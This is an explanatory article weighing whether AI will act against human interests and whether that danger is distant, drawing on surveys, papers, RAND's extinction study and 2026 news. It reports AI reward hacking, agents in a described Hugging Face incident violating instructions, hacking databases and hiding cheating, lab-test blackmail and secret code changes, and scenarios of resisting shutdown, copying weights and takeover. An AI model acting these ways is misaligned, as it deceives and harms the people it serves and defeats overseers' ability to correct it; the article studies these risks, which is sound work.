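# Whether AI will act against human interests, and whether that risk is distant

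## What it means for AI to act against human interests

Researchers, governments and AI companies disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will come to act against human interests, and about how soon. The dispute mostly concerns general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. People in the field call the most capable current models frontier models. The danger described in the research literature is less dramatic than the familiar one from films, in which machines come to hate their makers and rise against them.

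### How a model gets its aims

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, often billions of them. Programmers don't write the weights by hand; they are set by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this process. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or audio and have it predict, for instance, the next word of a passage. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make a better one more likely. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting model has a broad range of information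 but no particular disposition to be helpful.

Post-training turns this base model into a product. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. The scores may come from people who mark which answers they prefer or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

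A plain chatbot replies and waits for the next message, while an AI agent pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Both may use the same model. The difference is the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. It gives the model a goal, often a sentence typed by a user, lets it issue commands, feeds back the results and keeps notes between steps. This matters for safety because an agent can act on its errors. An agent that is wrong about a database may delete it before anyone has read the agent's reasoning, whereas a chatbot with the same error would only give a false answer.

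Developers choose what to reward during training, but no one writes an aim into the model directly. The system's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour reliably tends towards, are whatever that training produces. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A system whose aims or conduct don't match is misaligned.

AI systems sometimes act against human interests because the score they are trained to maximize is a poor measure of the goal. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems more convincing but did not make their answers more accurate, because the evaluators could only reward answers that looked correct to them. Researchers call this mismatch between score and goal "goal misspecification". They call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score in a way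 the task's designers did not intend.

An AI system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound scoring system. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Collecting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards throughout training, so researchers could not have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned. Looking inside the model does not yet settle such questions either, because researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Good behaviour in one setting also does not guarantee good behaviour in another. For example, users have bypassed some models' safeguards simply by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

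### Four sources of harm

Misaligned aims are only one way AI can damage human interests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts severe harms by cause, on the ground that different causes need different remedies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses similar categories but treats accidents as something that makes every other risk worse rather than as a separate category. The table keeps accidents as a separate category, called malfunction.

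| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example | Where remedies lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm | A hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure | Security, limits on access, monitoring of use |
| Malfunction | The system makes an error with harmful results | An agent running a power grid has no record that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut | Testing, gradual release, automatic checks on actions |
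| Misaligned aims | The system pursues something its developers did not intend | A system gives confident answers that pass human inspection, although its own information shows them to be false | Better oversight in training, tight limits on what the system can reach |
| A whole system in which no part has a bad aim | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly | AI-generated material piles up until people struggle to tell truth from fiction | New norms and institutions |

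The hardest distinction to draw is between malfunction and misaligned aims, because both can produce the same wrong answer. For Shah and colleagues, the difference is whether the system "knows" that it is causing harm its developer did not intend, though they say they use the word very broadly, so that it covers even an ingrained bias. A more practical guide is how greater ability affects the harm. A more capable grid controller would make fewer errors of the kind in the table, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes. A system with misaligned aims can do more harm as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong thing.

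Alignment does not prevent misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. Solving the problem of AI's aims could therefore leave a larger problem of misuse by people.

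Harm from a whole system is the least familiar of the four sources. Shah and colleagues define it as harm that would not be prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one AI's alignment or one AI's safety controls. They leave it outside their technical programme because a single developer can do little about it. A single case may involve more than one source. For example, a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company that holds them.

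Loss of control is an outcome with several possible causes. It means that people can no longer correct, limit or switch off important AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, so a program that misbehaves until someone restarts it does not count. Somebody might deliberately direct a system to escape control, or a misaligned system might resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its aim. People could also come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control lapses without any system resisting. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood. Some find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that the necessary abilities will never appear or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

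### Why "hostile" misleads

AI can act against human interests without wishing people ill, although the convenient label "hostile AI" suggests otherwise. In misuse, the ill will comes from a person. The other sources of such behaviour, including the one illustrated by the coin-collecting agent, involve none. Bengio and colleagues define even deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and make no assumption about whether an AI system is conscious or feels anything.

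Hostile language is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI is. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. No one had intended such output, so it was misalignment, but threats from a program that only prints text do limited damage. An agent that controls a power grid and has a slightly wrong goal could do much more damage without saying anything hostile.

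An AI system can act against human interests merely by being indifferent to them, because it gives them weight only as far as its training or instructions make it. Some researchers go further and argue that very different final goals would lead an agent to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, a claim they call instrumental convergence. Well-meant instructions can also lead to harm. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, whose machines have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. The story shows only that a benevolent instruction can have terrible readings.

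People may not be able to switch off a machine, even one that merely does not care about them. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently clever machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and later have robots take their place. His argument assumes a machine with far more influence than a chatbot has, so its force depends a good deal on when such machines might exist.

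### Three meanings of "distant"

Someone who calls the risk distant may mean that dangerous systems are many years away, that many technical steps remain regardless of how fast people complete them, or that the risk deserves little attention now. In ordinary argument, people treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others, even though each can be true while the other two are false.

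Suppose a single discovery separates today's AI from a dangerous kind, and nobody makes it for forty years. The danger is then many years away, although only one step remains. If adequate safeguards would also take forty years to develop, work on them needs to begin now.

Suppose instead that the path contains dozens of advances, and that AI systems do most of the research. Shah and colleagues plan for something like this. They expect no large sudden jump in general capabilities as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually. But they deliberately assume no limit on how quickly advances follow one another in calendar time, because automated research might speed up further research. Many advances could then fit into a few years, and people would have little time to notice problems and react. That would be a reason to give the risk more attention in advance.

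A risk can also be low priority without being distant. A danger might be two years and one step away and still deserve little attention today if ordinary testing would expose it in time and an easy fix were ready, or if nothing anyone could do now would make a difference. Whether either condition holds depends on the available remedies, so it can't be settled by forecasting when the danger will arrive.

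### The worry before modern AI

These distinctions were already half stated in the earliest writing on the subject. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a partly satirical letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would overtake humanity "in the course of ages", and imagined them free of jealousy and avarice and likely to treat people as kindly as people treat their horses and dogs. But he thought the process had already begun, since more people were tending machines every day. If it was no longer possible to destroy every machine, he wrote, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed the danger in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. If machines were to surpass people at all, he expected it almost certainly within the next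 thousand years, which made the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and a reasonable cause for anxiety. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed every human intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage in which Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He wrongly thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early. By 1998 he no longer thought of such machines as tools, though he did not think them hostile. He suspected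 that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines, as Gray (2023) recounts in *The human era is ending*.

Many people think that AI could one day act against human interests but that the danger is far off. Others think it is a few years away. A third group holds that people already live inside machine systems, which some writers say include corporations and markets, and that these systems can work against people even if no machine is hostile.

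## The case that the danger is distant

People who think the danger is distant usually rely on one of three arguments. Some hold that current machines lack abilities they would need to do large-scale harm. Others expect society to adopt even very capable AI slowly, under the kinds of rules that made earlier technologies acceptably safe. A few researchers have examined the physical steps a machine would have to take to wipe out humanity and found them extremely hard. The arguments are independent, so a breakthrough in AI research could refute the first without weakening the other two.

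### Machines are too limited

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford University and helped start the research group Google Brain. In 2015, when Ng worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, a reporter asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng answered that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he added that in hundreds of years people may have colonised Mars and may be dying of pollution there, but that nobody can work on that productively now.

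The comparison combines an estimate that the danger is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away with a judgement that early work on it would be wasted. Ng gave reasons only for the estimate, which doesn't by itself show that early work would be wasted. He saw no path from existing software to software that turns evil or becomes conscious, but AI can act against human interests without doing either. His stronger reason was about learning. Translation programs of the time had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people. Ng inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

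Some new ideas arrived quickly. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and chatbots that use it now translate fluently between English and Chinese. But they did not learn to do this as people do. They were trained on vastly more text than the programs Ng described, so his point about how much data machines need still holds, even though the gap in translation that led him to it has mostly closed.

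In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng said he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, though he could no more prove it impossible than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't bring aliens to wipe us out. He then estimated the probability of one scenario over the next hundred years by splitting it into three steps. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), the other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplied together, these give a probability of less than 1 in 10 million.

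Ng called the figure hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. The method is useful because it shows exactly where two people disagree, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Someone who rates the same steps at 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 gets 1 in 200. The steps are also linked. A system that can deceive every other leading AI is probably better than most at obtaining weapons, so the last probability should rise once the system has escaped notice. If developers train all the leading systems by similar methods, the systems may share the same fault, which would make them bad at catching it in one another.

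Ng's position has barely changed since. In September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). He accepts that AI brings real dangers, including cyberattacks, and wants the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems" (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*). The following month he compared AI with aviation, saying that engineers can't control aeroplanes perfectly but control them pretty well because they have kept finding and fixing faults (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026).

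Aviation became safe partly because each crash was limited in size and left other people free to study the wreckage. Known AI failures have also been limited and open to study, so the comparison fits them well. It fits loss of control less well, because that is by definition impossible to reverse, or reversible only at enormous sacrifice. Ng's optimism therefore depends on smaller failures coming first and on developers learning enough from them.

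Ng also says that companies stoke fear to win publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block rivals who give their models away. Companies do have those incentives. Constantin, whose outlet looked into the wave of warnings in September 2026, writes that it found imitation but no coordination. Whether a warning is true depends on what the machines can do, not on who profits from it. Yann LeCun makes the most detailed sceptical argument on that question.

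LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris start-up that has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial stake. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* gives his technical argument from a debate with Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a finite vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every option. A video can continue in endless ways, so nobody can list every possibility for its next second. LeCun says this is why attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for twenty years. He thinks a system that learns by predicting tokens will not acquire the grasp of gravity and solid objects that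 a child picks up within months.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, set out in Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers train a large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is almost all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes a token, that is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has also taken in roughly 100 terabytes through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text can never produce human-level AI.

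The calculation shows how small a part of experience text is, but bytes are only a rough measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last, while text contains knowledge that writers have already condensed. People who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence. And the conclusion applies only to models trained on text alone, which is no longer how developers train frontier models.

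Brown replied in the debate that a simple rule can produce complicated abilities at a large enough scale, as evolution shows. He pointed out that language models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems not in their training data, and he saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

LeCun has kept to his view throughout 2026. In an April lecture he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In June he was a little milder, allowing that better language models might be one path but "kind of a slow way", and said that no data centre would hold a "country of geniuses" the following year (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026). In September he told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that language models are very limited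 and offer no viable route to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" if it still could not drive a car anywhere, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, or match an untrained eight-year-old at physical tasks. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that users responded that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were carrying paying customers.

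The table compares the limits that Ng and LeCun named with the state of AI in December 2026. The entry on memory comes from The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and the one on pets comes from Mint's *This AI pioneer thinks today's AI is dumber than a cat*, a 2024 interview.

| Limit | Who named it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
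| Machines translate far worse than people | Ng, 2015 | Fallen |
| Human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms | Ng, 2015; LeCun, 2026 | Open. The transformer was a new design, and researchers disagree about whether AI needs another |
| Machines need far more text than a person to learn language | Ng, 2015; LeCun, 2025 | Stands |
| Language models only mimic the structure of language and do not really reason | LeCun, 2026 | Fallen for mathematics and programming, where they solve problems that defeated experts |
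| Language models keep no lasting memory of what they do | LeCun, 2026 | Partly stands. A conversation does not normally change a model's weights, but the software around an agent can store notes for it |
| AI falls short of a cat or dog | LeCun, 2024 | Stands for movement and physical sense, and makes little sense for anything involving language |
| No car can drive itself everywhere that a person can | LeCun, 2026 | Stands, although driverless taxis work in some cities |
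| No robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old | LeCun, 2026 | Stands |

Driving shows that a limit can remain strictly true while mattering less in practice. No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can drive, but Waymo runs paid driverless rides in several US cities. Lists of limits also become outdated. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* described language models as showing no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, and pointed to a disappointing release from OpenAI, a year before the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

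AI has overcome limits in language, mathematics and code, and its remaining limits are mostly in the physical world. Those remaining limits are weak evidence that the danger is distant, because an AI system can break into a computer or deceive someone without a body. The OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 worked entirely through software. LeCun himself acknowledges that language models have become very good at writing code.

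AI research also consists largely of code, mathematics and experiments on computers. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human preferences and later headed safety at the US government's AI agency. In his lectures, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) introduces, he says he expects AI to automate AI research, as it has already begun to automate mathematics. If he is right, language models could help find the designs that LeCun says are missing.

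LeCun hopes for faster progress with his world models, which are meant to predict what matters in a scene, using a compressed internal description of it, and to ignore unpredictable detail such as individual pixels. He says this might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". So even if his technical argument is entirely correct, the danger is only as distant as the next successful design. He is also reassured because he thinks people can control the kind of system he wants, which works towards objectives people have set. On TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, he named "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, since people will get nearly everything they read through AI. Concentrated ownership could create that danger however intelligent AI becomes.

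### Adoption is slow and institutions hold

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that could hold even if AI overcame every limit in the table. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through the choices of people and institutions. They call all three technologies "normal", by which they do not mean minor. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, and told readers of their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that anyone persuaded by a weak release had perhaps misunderstood the thesis.

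The argument turns on the difference between a capable model and a changed world. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path between them into stages:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws.

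Progress in a laboratory speeds up invention directly but does much less to speed up the later stages, whose pace depends on training, budgets, contracts and legislation. Narayanan's favourite example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, changed nothing else, and gained little. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they realised that electricity could deliver power anywhere in a building and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan used this example in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and predicted that reorganising work around AI would also take decades. He said this had not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early.

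Figures on use can mislead for the same reason. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved and spread a great deal since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the gap between trying a tool and reorganising a job around it still matters.

New AI methods are adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these programs still rely on decades-old statistical methods, and none uses transformers. There is good reason for caution. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but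 missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

The authors conclude from this that ordinary safety engineering and regulation should be enough. Because use spreads in steps, people can test a system in one setting before they trust it in another, and regulators can demand evidence before they allow it into a hospital or a car. Institutions also adapt when something goes wrong. Markets, for example, introduced new automatic trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The authors expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI systems, and they regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They therefore see no need for a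 technical breakthrough in alignment or for drastic limits on research. They favour resilience, meaning a society that can absorb failures and recover, and they think emergency measures against a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. Narayanan answered that he takes AI seriously and considers existential threats a valid worry. But he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects, good or bad, and expects those effects to take "decades, not months or years".

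A harder objection is that these bottlenecks don't hold back a system that acts against people's wishes, because it doesn't need their approval. Employers, regulators and customers slow a technology down because it needs their cooperation before it can do useful work, and Narayanan himself says the obstacles are greatest for those who want to integrate AI into the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so they did their damage before they had reached the stages of adoption and diffusion. AI companies are also the first to use their own models, and a company that uses its newest model to build the next one can skip most of the steps that delay everybody else.

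Narayanan and Kapoor have spent much of 2026 on problems of this sort. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes a May essay on whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention, which urges readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". An August essay presents two case studies as early evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In September they published more than 13,000 words on the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between computer-security specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss making companies liable and accept that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that needs investment.

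Their position has become more conditional as a result. In the July talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a good answer about jobs, which depend on how employers reorganise, but a weaker one about loss of control, which might begin inside a single company. The history of electricity is strong evidence that jobs and economic growth will change slowly, though there is no comparable history for machines that pursue their own aims.

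### The physical world resists

Even a very capable AI system that had escaped its makers would have to deal with a large planet full of people. RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied how much this protects humanity and published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

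Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread to be wiped out. They tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking for such scenarios, using threats that many people already think could end humanity. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

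The team judged that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the planet's farmland. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the report also found that safeguards in nuclear command systems prevent AI from causing the weapons' use "at present". That could change if governments involve AI in nuclear decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

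The team considered extinction by engineered pathogens plausible but difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone it reached, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, so causing extinction would also require finding them. In the report's scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack with help from AI.

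Deliberately changing the atmosphere also remained a possible way to cause human extinction. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a "true extinction threat". The researchers were less clear about what AI would contribute, and The Sociable adds that they could not rule out a combination of methods.

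Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. He thought none of this could happen by accident, but he did not rule out developers building a system with all four abilities, even without meaning to.

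Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in September 2026 that a design for a virus is a long way from a working virus. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. Laws and controls on supplies add further obstacles. Ng similarly told the Senate that a chatbot can tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard.

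The usual reply is that a machine can get people to do the physical work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, told Scripps News that researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick somebody into making something dangerous. The system would then not need robots, but Xing's main objection would remain, because the person in the laboratory would still face all the difficulties he describes. The reply is a stronger answer to the point about supply controls, which do less to stop people who have a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory.

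Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of such scenarios. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof by evidence, and that without this requirement it comes to resemble a religious argument. The same article includes an example of the reasoning she objects to, from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. When Khlaaf points out that nuclear systems are not connected to the public internet, Soares answers that the AI he fears would not need existing weapons and could build better ones from almost nothing. If proponents can answer every specific obstacle by imagining a more inventive machine, no obstacle can count as evidence against the scenario. Xing calls this "handwaving" and says legislation needs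 a chain of physical evidence.

The objection is strong against that version of the claim. People can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur, without predicting its moves, because they have a record of thousands of past games. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence. But researchers can test much of the case for danger. They can check whether AI systems disobey instructions, conceal what they do or resist being switched off, and the results could support or weaken that case. Ng proposed a test for biological weapons. He argued that well-funded drug companies should be turning out many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to make a weapon, so a sudden abundance of cures would be an early warning.

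Khlaaf's standard also applies to reassuring claims. Ng said that proving AI can't kill everyone is like proving a negative, so the claim that it never will is no easier to test. The RAND team avoided this difficulty by stating the reassuring view as a hypothesis and trying to disprove it. Two of their three scenarios remained possible.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published the month after RAND's report, objects to the order of events that RAND assumed. The Observatory supposes that an AI has already taken control of society. The AI would then not need exotic technology, because it could give orders to people and take as long as it liked. Survivors in remote places are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but much less of one to an AI with centuries to act. However, the Observatory assumes the AI's takeover, which is the hardest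 part. RAND's evidence is about the difficulty of killing everyone, and it neither supports nor undermines the idea that an AI could take control.

People can also lose control to an AI that isn't trying to kill them. An AI that wanted computers, money or influence might have reason to keep people alive and working, because it would need them to run the power stations. Christiano's lectures treat a takeover as a danger in its own right, and include the possibility that a large group of AI agents overthrows a government. Smaller disasters are also possible. CityNews reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents could seize a large part of the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, though some experts consider a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched.

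Two of Vermeer's four requirements do not apply when the question is whether an AI system could take control. It would not need extinction as its objective, and it would not have to survive without people to maintain it. It would still have to gain access to important systems and persuade or deceive people for long enough to keep that access.

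## The case that the danger is years away, not decades

People who expect the danger within years accept that an AI system could not take control without access to important systems and an ability to deceive people. They think developers may soon build a system that has both, and that current training methods give little assurance that it wouldn't try. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will soon exceed human experts in most fields.
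2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the aims its makers want.
3. A capable agent with other aims has reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. People could not stop a sufficiently capable agent of this kind.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds its case from similar steps. Only the premise about human experts contains a date. Someone who doubts that premise but accepts the rest should expect the same danger later, while someone who rejects any of the others has reason to feel reassured regardless of the date.

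### AI will soon exceed human experts

The main evidence is how fast AI has improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei pointed out that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Mathematics changed even faster. In a November lecture in Toronto, Christiano said that AI had produced a surge of mathematical advances in October that surpassed the previous decade's, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He thinks the two fields are much alike, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Machine learning is messier and its experiments need scarce computing power, but it attracts more investment because the companies badly want to automate it.

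AI's improvement may not stop at the level of the best people. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. Mathematics and programming have a similar advantage, because a computer can check a proof or run code. Nobody can check a business strategy or a foreign policy that way. The premise is weakest here, because it is a claim about most fields, and the fastest progress has come in those where answers are easy to check.

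Outsiders also can't fully examine the evidence that progress is speeding up. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They reported on 5 November that its models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity relays another doubt, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. If spending explains most of the gain, progress will slow when money or chips run short. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 blog post whose author takes early dates seriously, lists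 a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the reasons human-level AI might arrive later.

### Training may leave it with the wrong aims

The coin-collecting agent learned a goal its trainers did not intend, even though they had scored it correctly. Flawed scoring can produce odder behavior. Thorstad's philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

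Christiano argues that even sophisticated language models, when trained by reward, still learn to pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Anthropic runs a large alignment research programme, yet Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the company's controlled tests of frontier models have still turned up simulated blackmail, secret changes to code and help with fraud.

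These examples don't establish how bad the wrong aims would be. Thorstad notes that a system which gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would be nothing to fear. He also revisits a well-known scenario by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. The model refused at once and replied that it would want to save lives without causing needless harm. Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean and what they object to, whereas the agent with the bucket had no such knowledge.

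A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, accepts that the agents in the Hugging Face attack violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. The agents could probably have explained beforehand, if asked, why all of this was wrong. So there is good evidence that training leaves faults that understanding alone doesn't correct, but much less evidence that those faults would be bad enough for a system to accept the ruin of humanity.

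### Why different aims lead to the same steps

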